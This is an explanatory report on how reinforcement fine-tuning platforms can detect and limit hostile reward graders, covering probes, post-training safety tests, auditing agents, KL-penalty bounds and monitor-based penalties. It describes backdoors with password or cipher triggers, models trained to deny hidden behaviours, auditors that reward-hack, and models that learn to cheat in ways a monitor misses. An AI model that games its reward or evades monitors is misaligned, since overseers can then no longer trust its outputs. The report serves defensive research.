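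This is encouraging evidence from only one kind of informed attacker, and Huang and colleagues leave other kinds to future work.

### What the theorem adds

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how often Bait can miss a harmful grader. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and C and that the grader prefers the probes by an average of β. For an attacker who doesn't try to evade the defence,

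probability of a miss ≤ 2 × exp( −n × β² / (2C²) )

where n is the number of probes or the number of the model's own answers, whichever is smaller.

The proof uses the fact that δ can be negative only if the probes average at least β/2 less than expected or the model's own answers average at least β/2 more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the probability of each, and the theorem's bound is the sum of the two limits.

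With six probes in a group of 24 and an expected divergence of half the reward range, n is 6 and β is C/2, so the bound is 2 × exp(−0.75), or about 0.94. This guarantees a detection rate of only about 6% for the harmful grader, whereas Bait detected it more than 90% of the time in the experiments. With one probe, the bound is 1.76, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Larger gaps lower the bound somewhat. In the experiments, the harmful grader gave most probes between 6 and 10 points out of 10 and most of the model's own answers between 0 and 2. If β is 0.7C, the bound falls to 0.46. With β at half the range, the platform would need at least 30 probes and 30 of the model's own answers for each prompt to bring the bound below 0.05.

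Part of the problem is the proof, which is looser than it needs to be. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once to the difference between the averages, instead of separately to each, gives

probability of a miss ≤ exp( −2β² / (C² × (1/ε + 1/(G − ε))) )

For six probes in 24 answers and β = C/2, this is exp(−2.25), or about 0.11. That is close to the measured rates, but the theorem assumes that all 24 scores vary independently around fixed averages. Real prompts differ, and a hostile provider need not satisfy the assumption. The experiments are therefore better evidence for Bait than the theorem is.

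The theorem also assumes that β is positive, meaning that the harmful grader prefers the probes. If a grader rewards a kind of harm that the probes don't contain, β can be zero or negative, in which case the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

### Harm that the probes miss

One example is Wang and colleagues' grader, which rewarded inaccurate answers to ordinary questions about health, law and cars. The Bait model might well give ordinary answers to these questions. As the customer's model learned to give wrong answers, its scores would rise above those of the probes. The divergence would then become negative, and Bait would stop raising alarms.

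The same applies to a grader that gradually teaches a model to flatter its users or favour one political party. Such a grader may look safe because it gives a low score to an answer that openly promotes violence. Matched pairs of answers could reveal the slant, but the platform would have to decide in advance which slants to test for.

Each additional test takes up space in the group. If a platform divided the six default probes among overt harm, flattery and factual errors, it would have only two for each, close to the number that gave weak protection against an informed attacker. It could instead test for different problems on different prompts, but it would then take longer to detect any one of them.

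Rewards that turn harmful only under rare conditions are hard to find before training, because the platform may not try the right prompt. Probing during training has an advantage because a rule that never applies to the training prompts never influences the model, and when a rule does apply, Bait has an even chance of probing the affected group. But a clean grader doesn't guarantee a safe model. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned training prompts can produce harmful behaviour that appears only with a trigger, even when the program that checks the answers is unchanged.

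Probes also reveal only what a grader prefers, not why, so they can't separate the authorised security laboratory from the criminal gang.

### What happens to a wrongly flagged customer

Reversing the rewards is harmless only when all the scores are equal. Suppose an honest customer is teaching a model mathematics, and 2 of the model's 18 answers are correct. By chance, 1 of the 6 probes is correct. The probes average 0.17 and the model's answers average 0.11, so δ is positive and Bait reverses the rewards. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of −2.83 and each wrong one gets 0.35, so the update teaches the model to give wrong answers.

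This could happen often if the Bait model is as good at the customer's task as the model in training. That is plausible, because removing a model's refusals usually leaves its other abilities intact. If both models solve a problem 40% of the time, the probes do at least as well as the model's own answers in about 54% of groups. Bait would reverse roughly half of the honest groups and not the rest, so their effects would largely cancel out. The model would have to improve to avoid these false alarms, which would hinder that improvement. It might still make some progress from the groups without probes if the platform used their rewards unchanged.

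The published results show no such problem, but the experiments may not have tested for it. The model started with almost no correct answers on the card game, and the paper gives no starting accuracy for the household and shopping tasks. Many paying customers would start with intermediate accuracy, since OpenAI tells them reinforcement fine-tuning needs a model that already has some success at the task.

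The platform could discard flagged groups instead of reversing them. An honest customer whose groups were flagged would then lose some training time, but the model wouldn't learn the opposite of what the customer wanted. However, discarding protects less well against a hostile grader. If Bait misses 30% of a hostile grader's groups, reversing the other 70% more than offsets them, whereas discarding the 70% still leaves the model training on the missed groups. Discarding would also do nothing about groups without probes.

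Another option is to pause the job and ask the customer about it, so that a careless customer can fix the grader and a hospital or security laboratory can explain it. Microsoft's service already pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs automatically when their cost reaches $5,000.

Pausing training would alert a malicious customer, but reversing the rewards might too. OpenAI shows customers the average reward at each step, and a model trained on reversed rewards would tend to score worse. An honest customer would see the same decline and probably waste time looking for a nonexistent mistake in the grader. Microsoft seems to treat honest customers more fairly when its file screening rejects a job, because it tells them the type of harm it detected and charges nothing.

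## Testing the trained model before it is served

A platform can also test the trained model instead of examining the grader. It then doesn't need to know what the customer intended. If the model gives instructions for making a weapon, the platform can refuse to serve it, whether the customer was hostile, careless or the victim of an intruder. The test works equally well whether the grader is a string check or a remote endpoint. But it still can't distinguish a security laboratory from a criminal gang, and it happens only after the customer has waited for the whole job and the platform has used the computing power.

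### What the platforms publish about their tests

OpenAI's test is the best documented. When a job finishes, OpenAI checks the model's answers in 13 categories. Most concern hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content or instructions for illicit acts. The rest cover sensitive data, propaganda and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category was responsible. When a customer pauses a job, OpenAI saves a copy of the model and screens it before the customer can use it. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the test by pausing just before the end. OpenAI's guide doesn't give each category's pass threshold or the number of prompts.

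The test's results aren't always consistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a model failed the test although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that the test was at fault.

Microsoft simulates conversations with the trained model and looks for the same four kinds of content that it looks for in the training file. Customers can't change the thresholds, and the service keeps only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable". This description covers only older models, which Microsoft doesn't offer for reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning says customers can deploy the latest checkpoint after an automatic pause, and doesn't mention a safety test. But *What's New in Azure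 AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025) says that a paused job's checkpoint becomes deployable after a safety evaluation, and that Microsoft introduced pausing for reasoning models first, so the test probably applies to o4-mini too.

Amazon doesn't appear to have published any safety test for models trained on customers' rewards. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes the process from prompts to finished model but doesn't mention a safety test, and *Access and security for Amazon Nova models* covers only permissions. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't appear to have published one for Tinker either. Both companies may run tests they don't describe.

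### What 1,000 harmless answers prove

Suppose a platform draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large collection of dangerous requests, and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate on that collection were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, its chance of passing a test of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts without a failure is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect result, so the platform can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. For n prompts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which gives 3% for 100 prompts and 0.03% for 10,000. The platform can also calculate a limit when the model fails on some prompts. For example, ten failures in 1,000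 prompts put the rate below about 1.7%.

A rate of 0.3% may be too high for some purposes, since a million such requests could still produce 3,000 harmful answers.

The prompts must also be independent. If the platform wrote 1,000 prompts by rewording 20 requests 50 times each, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the test has only 20 independent results and the limit is about 14%.

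Testing several categories weakens the conclusion a little. With 1,000 perfect results in each of 13 categories, each 0.3% limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all 13 limits hold at once, the platform has to raise each one to about 0.55%.

Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. A model that fails on 0.5% of dangerous requests has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 1,000 prompts without a failure. But if a customer trains 100 such models and the platform tests each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 49%. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run whose model fails the test, which makes retries cheap. A platform could count a customer's failed tests across jobs and make the next test stricter after each one.

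### Untested prompts and hidden triggers

The limit applies only to the collection the platform drew its prompts from. If all 1,000 were in English, the test didn't measure how the model responds to the same requests in Kashmiri, and another 100,000 English prompts wouldn't change that. People who want harmful answers also look for wording that works rather than choosing prompts at random.

An extreme case is a model that behaves normally unless a request contains a password. If the password occurs in one in a million of the prompts in the platform's collection, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it, so the model will almost certainly pass. The test's upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate is correct for the collection, where the model fails on only a millionth of the prompts, but the model can fail every time for a customer who knows the password. Guessing the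 password is impractical, since ten random letters can form about 140 trillion different strings.

A hostile grader could train such a model by rewarding harmful answers only when the prompt contains the password. The password must then appear in the training prompts, so the platform can take recurring phrases and system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the customer's data and add them to its own test questions. This works less well if the trigger is a topic or writing style, because a search for repeated phrases would not isolate it.

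### Changes that the harm categories miss

Most of OpenAI's and Microsoft's categories describe the content of a single answer, but dishonesty, loyalty and political slant often can't be seen in one answer. The propaganda category might catch praise for an extremist group, but a content filter wouldn't flag a policy analysis that slightly favours one country's interests. That slant shows only when somebody compares many answers or asks matched questions about two countries.

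The same problem applies to honesty. If a model tells users that their mistaken sums are correct, each answer looks polite and harmless, and the tester has to know the right sum to notice the error. OpenAI's advice category might cover some dangerous medical errors, but none of the 13 categories is about truthfulness. The models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tasks passed a test for open malice, although they had become more deceptive.

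As with probes, the platform has to think of each trait before it can test for it.

### Auditors that search for hidden behaviour

Researchers have tried to solve this with auditing agents, language models that question another model over many turns and form their own hypotheses about it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing such agents. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, deference to users who are wrong, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit it, either by showing them good evasions or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

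The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied fragments of text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

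The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model trained on a customer's rewards also learns from answers to prompts, so it may be closer to the second group. A hostile grader could make the model even harder to audit by rewarding denials.

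Some tools made the auditor worse. With one that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, overall success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent time on these false reports.

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, and the benchmark doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so these percentages don't measure what a platform also needs to know: how often the auditor would flag an innocent customer's model.

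*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) addressed false alarms while training Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit models whose hidden behaviours came from secret instructions. Of the first two rewards, one scored how concerning the findings were and the other scored only whether the result was right. Both led to reward hacking, in which the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but the auditor also needed practice on models with no hidden behaviours.

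When such models made up half of its training, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The more powerful Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for audit quality. The auditor also transferred to AuditBench's models. A small auditor that matches a large one matters to a platform that would have to audit every job, though a quality score doesn't measure what share of hostile models the auditor would catch.

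### Audits built for fine-tuning services

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) is the study closest to a platform's own problem. Its auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the customer's training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The auditor ran 20 times on each of 13 fine-tuned models, eight from known attacks and five from harmless jobs. In every attack, the individual training examples looked innocent enough to pass OpenAI's content filter.

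| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools, including data summaries and Python | 56.2% |

The adapted benchmark helped because ordinary questions did not reveal several of the attacks. One model answered harmful requests only when they were written in a cipher. The auditor worked out the cipher from the training data, used it to ask for bomb-making instructions, and decoded the reply. The same question had only confused the original model.

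The false alarm rate is estimated from only 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models, so 1% means one false alarm. Even if those audits were independent, the true rate could be nearly 5%. This makes the detection rates uncertain too, because they can change sharply with the false alarm rate. With every tool except Python, the auditor detected 4.2% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1% and 59.5% at 5%, presumably because a few harmless jobs received very high scores.

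Some of those alarms had a basis, because the model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. A skilled auditor can also get an ordinary model to misbehave, so better auditors don't necessarily raise fewer false alarms. Running ten separate audits and having a second agent review them did help, raising detection without any false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4% using only the training data and questions.

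Even if the auditor's false alarm rate were really 1%, that would be too high for automatic bans. If one job in 1,000 is hostile, 100,000 jobs include 100 hostile ones, and the auditor would catch about 56 of them. It would also flag about 1,000 honest jobs, so only about one alarm in 19 would be correct. That may be accurate enough for choosing which jobs a person should review.

All of these attacks used supervised fine-tuning. The upload for a reinforcement job reveals less than a supervised training file, and an auditor that could only query the two models detected almost nothing. The platform could instead give the auditor its log of the model's answers and their scores. That log might reveal more than a customer's training file because it shows what the grader rewarded, but apparently no one has published a test of this.

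### Looking for what changed

The platform has the original model, so it can also search for differences without guessing what they might be. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary web text. At each position, it subtracts the original model's logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token, from the fine-tuned model's and records the tokens with the largest increases. It then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded across the whole text. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in an article about something else, so the word ends up near the top of the ranking.

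In models with deliberately implanted biases, one pass of this method found tokens related to more than a third of the biases, which gives a human auditor a useful start. According to Kocher and colleagues, some expert teams in an earlier exercise with 52 hidden biases failed even after tens of hours of work. In another exercise, auditors had to distinguish deliberately underperforming models from normal ones, and classified only one in five correctly.

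The traces may be fainter after reinforcement fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that their attack barely changed the model's probabilities on ordinary prompts, and this method relies on ordinary text. The platform could use the customer's prompts instead.

Detection becomes much easier when the auditor knows the customer's goal. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) considers a company that secretly trains its model to write needlessly long answers. The auditor, who has the original model and knows about the incentive, collects answers one at a time until the evidence is strong enough. For Qwen3-8B, one version of the test needed 1.08 answers on average, with false alarm rates between 1% and 6%. Versions that tried a range of possible strategies raised false alarms 8% to 20% of the time.

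In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), the auditor trains a copy of the model to show a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly it learns, since a model that already has the behaviour should need less training. The result depends heavily on what fraction of the weights the auditor trains. A platform that holds the weights can easily run this test, but it still has to suspect the right behaviour.

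### Monitoring and withdrawal

A model that passes its tests can still be harmful. If the platform serves the model itself, it sees users' actual requests, including any with the password that the test missed. The answers to those requests are still readable, so an ordinary content filter may catch the harmful ones. A cipher would hide both the request and the answer, and a slanted answer would look as harmless in service as in testing.

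According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company monitors its own models and all fine-tuned versions of them. It can block individual users of a customer's product, and it can revoke the access of a customer with repeated violations. It asks customers to stop blocked people from opening new accounts. Microsoft runs content filters and abuse detection on the OpenAI models it serves, and its prohibited uses also apply to fine-tuned models.

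Amazon's monitoring varies by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps suspicious traffic for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, but not for gpt-oss-20b. Bedrock customers can train this model with their own rewards, and it is the one that lost most of its refusals in two of the attacks described earlier. Bedrock may still run automated checks on it. For customised versions of Amazon's Nova models on its SageMaker service, Amazon runs automatic classifiers but does no human review and stores no conversations, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. This protects customers' privacy but leaves Amazon with little to examine if a customer disputes an alarm.

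Keeping the weights also lets a platform retest every stored model when researchers publish a new attack, and stop serving those that fail. The platform first has to find every copy. Microsoft lets customers copy a trained model to other regions and subscriptions within their organisation, and Muralidharan notes that deleting the original doesn't affect the copy.

None of this is possible once a customer can download the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* shows Tinker customers how to export a trained model for use elsewhere or publish it so that other Tinker users can load it. The company could test each model before either step, but a test before a download protects much less than one before serving, because the customer can run the downloaded model without filters or train away any refusals that remain.

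The remaining safeguard is a contract, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (last updated in July 2026), which binds anyone who downloads the weights the company releases, including modified versions. Under it, the company has a legal claim against a customer it can identify, but it can't see what the model is doing or switch it off.

Downloads add less risk for small open-weight models, which a criminal could have trained without Tinker.

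## Limiting how far any reward can move the model

Probes and safety tests find only the kinds of harm the platform looks for. A limit on how much training can change the model would apply to every grader, including one nobody has examined. The KL penalty seems to be such a limit, because it penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, whatever the reward is.

### The most a reward can do under a KL penalty

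For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities P(a) that maximise

Σₐ P(a) × r(a) − β × Σₐ P(a) × log( P(a) / R(a) )

where r(a) is the reward for answer a, R(a) is the answer's probability under the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities also have to add up to 1. The short proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles that condition with an extra constant λ. Setting the derivative for each P(a) to zero gives

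r(a) − β × ( log( P(a) / R(a) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

and solving for P(a) gives

P(a) = R(a) × exp( r(a)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is thus proportional to the old one times exp(r/β).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does Z, because it is an average of those values. So no matter who sets the reward, no answer or class of answers, such as all the harmful ones, can become more likely by more than a factor of e^(1/β). Refusals can't become rarer by more than that factor either.

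Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to a dangerous request 1 time in 10,000, and a hostile grader assigns a reward of 1 to harmful answers and 0 to all others.

| β | Largest possible factor | Harmful answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 99.998% |
| 0.01 | About 10⁴³ | Nearly 100% |

Only the penalty in the first row is strong enough that it would reassure a platform, and hardly anyone trains with one that strong. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402* describes a β of 0.01 as light, 0.05 as moderate and 0.1 or more as strong. *ARMOR* (2026) treats a β of 1 as extreme.

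To keep harmful answers below 1 in 1,000, the platform would need a factor of at most 10, which requires a β of at least 1/ln(10), or about 0.43. An honest customer could still benefit from training under that limit. With pass-or-fail rewards, the odds of success can rise tenfold, which takes a model from a 30% success rate to 81%. But a model that starts at 1% gets only to 9%, because the penalty limits rare correct answers as much as rare harmful ones. Even much weaker penalties seem to limit accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising β to 0.04 in training on mathematics delayed the model's collapse but left its accuracy well below what the paper's own method achieved.

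Many developers have dropped the penalty. In *Q&A 3*, part of a course on training language models, Lambert lists DAPO, Magistral and GLM-5 among the training recipes without it, and DeepSeek-R1 among those that kept it. Tinker also applies no penalty by default (β = 0). Lambert broadly agrees with a viewer's explanation that a reward based on checking the answer is the ground truth, so it leaves the model less to exploit. That reason does not apply when the grader is hostile.

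### Common code loosens the bound

The bound assumes that training weighs the raw reward against the penalty. Standard GRPO first divides rewards by their spread within the group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the consequences for pass-or-fail rewards. If the model currently earns the reward with probability p, the next optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of success by

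exp( 1 / (β × √(p(1 − p))) )

leaving out a small stabilising constant. When p is 1 in 10,000, the square root is 0.01, so the penalty is effectively 100 times weaker than β suggests. Real groups soften this. In a group of 24, no advantage can exceed 4.8, so a β of 1 acts more like 0.2 while harmful answers are rare.

The penalty may also not have the effect its formula implies. Adding up the KL divergence over every possible answer is infeasible, so training programs estimate it from the answers the model writes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators, each placed either in the reward or in the loss. The simplest estimator is the logarithm of P(a)/R(a). If a program puts it in the loss, its average effect on the weights is zero, so a platform could set β to 1 and restrain nothing. Of the four arrangements, only subtracting this logarithm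 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. GRPO usually puts the other estimator in the loss, which trained stably in the paper's experiments but optimises a different objective.

For answers one token long, it is easy to calculate where GRPO's usual code comes to rest. In large groups, the push towards harmful answers is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and once p is well above its starting value the penalty pulls back with a force of about β/(1 − p). The two balance when

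p = 1 / (1 + β²)

With β = 1, harmful answers settle at about 50% instead of 0.027%. With β = 0.1, they settle at 99% instead of 69%. These figures are only a rough guide because real answers are much longer, but they show that a platform can't work out the limit from its value of β.

A platform that controls the update can restore the bound by keeping rewards between 0 and 1, subtracting the logarithmic penalty from the reward, and skipping the division by the spread. Thinking Machines Lab already skips the division because dividing gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Alternatively, the platform can subtract the penalty first and then divide. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) criticises this order because it makes the strength of the penalty vary between prompts. That matters less for a security limit, since the division scales the reward and the penalty together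 and does not change their ratio.

Capping the reward does little under GRPO by itself, but it is essential here. If a customer could return scores up to 100, the largest factor would be e^(100/β). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) makes the related point that a KL penalty can fail to prevent harm when extreme reward values are too common, and that a bounded reward avoids the problem.

### What a real run does

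The formula describes the end point of perfect training. A short run will often stop before reaching it, which helps the platform, but a run can also end somewhere else. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real model trained with a small β may be unable to represent the ideal mixture of rewarded answers and may collapse onto a few of them, which then become far more common than the formula predicts. The penalty does little to prevent this because, as *ARMOR* explains, it discourages the model from giving answers that the reference model rarely gives, but not from dropping answers that the reference model would have given.

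A platform might limit the length of the run instead. AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* lists every setting that customers can change in multi-turn reinforcement jobs. The list includes clipping, with a default upper ratio of 1.2, and run length, with a default of 50 steps, but no KL penalty. Even if clipping were a hard limit, which it isn't, a token could become 20% more likely at every step, which compounds to a factor of about 9,100 over 50 steps. Customers can choose up to 1,000 steps.

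### Prompts outside the penalty's reach

Training programs calculate the penalty only on the customer's prompts, since those are the ones the model answers during training. The model can change by any amount on other prompts without increasing the penalty. Russinovich and colleagues' single-prompt attack did nearly all of its damage on those prompts.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, turned the formula for the optimum into a bound on safety. On any one prompt,

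change in the share of safe answers ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / (mean of w)

where s measures how safe an answer is, w is exp(r/β), and the covariance and the mean are those of the reference model's answers. If reward has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. In their experiments, training on mathematics and programming maintained or improved safety on five collections of harmful requests.

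That is good news for honest customers with well-designed graders. But a hostile customer picks a reward because it is related to safety, and the bound then allows the full rise to 69% in the example with β = 0.1. Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound based on another measure of distance between distributions. In the same example, that bound is about 69, which is uninformative because a share can never change by more than 1.

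### A small divergence can be a large change

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested how much damage can occur within a tight KL limit. They trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because either the penalty had no effect or the model learned nothing. So they built a hard limit into the model that capped total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

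The teacher learned to stay silent because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and shorter exchanges left room for more of them. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the reference model also assigned high probability to continued silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo compared conversations and rated the original model better than the 10-nat version 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

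Losing refusals is a similar change. Going from complying 1 time in 10,000 to always complying can take as little as ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats, of divergence per answer, which fits within the smaller of the two limits. Over an answer of 200 tokens, that averages only 0.046 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token. In their tests, longer conversations under the same total limit contained at least as large a share of silences.

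Their theoretical argument concerns much more capable systems. A model that learned by imitating people can't rule out simple behaviours in situations it has never seen, so it gives them some probability. Reinforcement learning can then greatly increase that probability without moving the model far from where it started. More training data raises the limit on how far the model can safely move, but only extremely slowly. They propose a more cautious reference model that would ask for help when its possible explanations of the data lead to different predictions, but nobody knows how to build a practical version.

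### Counting the bits in a reward

Another way to bound a customer's influence is to count the information in the scores. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) cites earlier arguments that a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most about one bit per sampled answer. At Amazon's default settings, a job has 50 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt. That makes 51,200 scores, which can carry at most 51,200 bits, or 6.4 kilobytes, if each is pass-or-fail.

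Limiting the size of the update would not tighten this bound. Services often train an adapter, a small set of new weights added to a frozen model. Tan and colleagues measured how many random bits adapters can store by training them to memorise meaningless text. Even a very small adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters held about 2.3 million bits, 45 times as many as the scores in Amazon's default job could supply. A platform could instead round the scores. A score with three decimal places can carry about ten bits, and rounding it to pass or fail reduces that to one, but honest customers could then no longer give partial credit.

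The few bits in a reward do make it hard to teach a model new facts. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training answers and trained the same adapter in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret, which left few or no correct guesses to reinforce. A hostile grader would probably have the same trouble teaching a model a chemical recipe it didn't already know.

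Removing refusals takes far less information, because the model can already comply. Picking out a behaviour that occurs 1 time in 10,000 takes log₂(10,000) bits, or about 13. A job that sampled eight answers to a single prompt in each of ten epochs would produce 80 pass-or-fail scores, which could carry up to 80 bits. The success of one-prompt attacks is therefore consistent with the information argument. Any bit limit loose enough for an honest customer's task would also allow these attacks.

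### Changing the scores of flagged answers

The platform can also run its own classifier on the model's answers and change the scores of those flagged as harmful, either by subtracting a penalty from the customer's score or by replacing the score with zero. These two methods can have quite different effects because GRPO compares answers only within a group. The table shows two groups of four answers, with the customer's scores in brackets.

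| Group | Subtract 2 from flagged answers | Set flagged answers to 0 | Set flagged answers to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flagged (1, 0.6), two refusals (0, 0) | −1, −1.4, 0, 0: favours refusing | 0, 0, 0, 0: no update | −1, −1, 0, 0: favours refusing |
| All flagged (1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −1, −1.4, −1.7, −1.9: favours the most harmful | 0, 0, 0, 0: no update | −1, −1, −1, −1: no update |

Subtracting an equal penalty from every harmful answer's reward works as long as the group contains a refusal. If every answer is harmful, GRPO cancels the penalty when it subtracts the group mean, which leaves the customer's ranking unchanged. The most harmful answer then gets an advantage of 1.47, the same as without the penalty. This failure becomes more common as an attack succeeds, because refusals become rarer.

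Zeroing removes the customer's ranking among the flagged answers. But if the customer also scores refusals 0, zeroing doesn't teach the model to refuse. If the customer scores refusals −1, zeroing makes the harmful answers the highest-scoring in the group. The platform therefore has to force the customer's scores into a known range, then give every flagged answer the same score below that range, as in the last column. This favours refusals when the group contains any and stops learning when it contains none.

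The penalty subtracted from harmful answers has to be larger than the whole range of scores the customer can return. With a penalty of 0.5, a harmful answer that the customer scored 1 still ends up with a higher reward than a refusal scored 0. If the customer could return scores of 100, a penalty of 2 would be too small to matter.

### How training finds the classifier's mistakes

All of these rules make safety depend on the platform's classifier instead of the customer's grader. That is an improvement if the customer is hostile, but the classifier will also flag the authorised laboratory's exploits, and even a few misses can strongly affect training. Suppose a group of 24 answers has 20 refusals scored 0, three flagged answers scored −1, and one harmful answer that the classifier missed, which keeps the customer's score of 1. The missed answer gets an advantage of 2.7, while each refusal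 gets 0.2. Training then teaches the model to produce more of the harmful answers that the classifier can't recognise.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed this in a reward-hacking experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle where the model had to reach a target number using each given number once. The model returned its solution as code, together with a test function, and got full reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number be used once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor, a program that watched for cheating, recognised only the tests that always pass.

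Without any defence, the model used such tests in most of its answers. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, it stopped using them and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A platform with the same monitor would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

They saw the same thing with a very small model, SmolLM2-135M, in six simpler settings. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected every word except "indeed", and a model trained with the penalty consistently used "indeed". When flagged answers were discarded instead of penalised, the cheating that remained was also mostly undetected.

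These results show that evasion can happen, but not how often, because the researchers chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail. A hostile customer could likewise design a grader that gives the highest rewards for harm the classifier is likely to miss.

### Putting the bad behaviour where the platform can delete it

Ward and colleagues propose a method, GRAFT, that uses the monitor without letting it affect the reward. The platform adds two small adapters to a frozen model. One is meant to hold the wanted behaviour and the other the unwanted behaviour. Both are active while the model writes its answers, and training then works as follows:

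1. If the monitor doesn't flag an answer, the update changes both adapters.
2. If the monitor flags an answer, the update changes only the unwanted-behaviour adapter, at double strength.
3. In between, the model practises a separate task that offers no opportunity to cheat, with only the wanted-behaviour adapter active.
4. After training, the platform deletes the unwanted-behaviour adapter.

A flagged answer keeps its full reward, so hiding cheating from the monitor doesn't increase the model's reward. The method also needs a modified Adam optimiser, because the standard one would largely cancel the effects of blocking and doubling updates.

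On the arithmetic puzzle, the model cheated in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were active, and almost never after the researchers deleted one. In a version with no way to cheat, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, on a par with the best alternatives. Deleting an adapter worked less well when the researchers hadn't separated the updates during training, and the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

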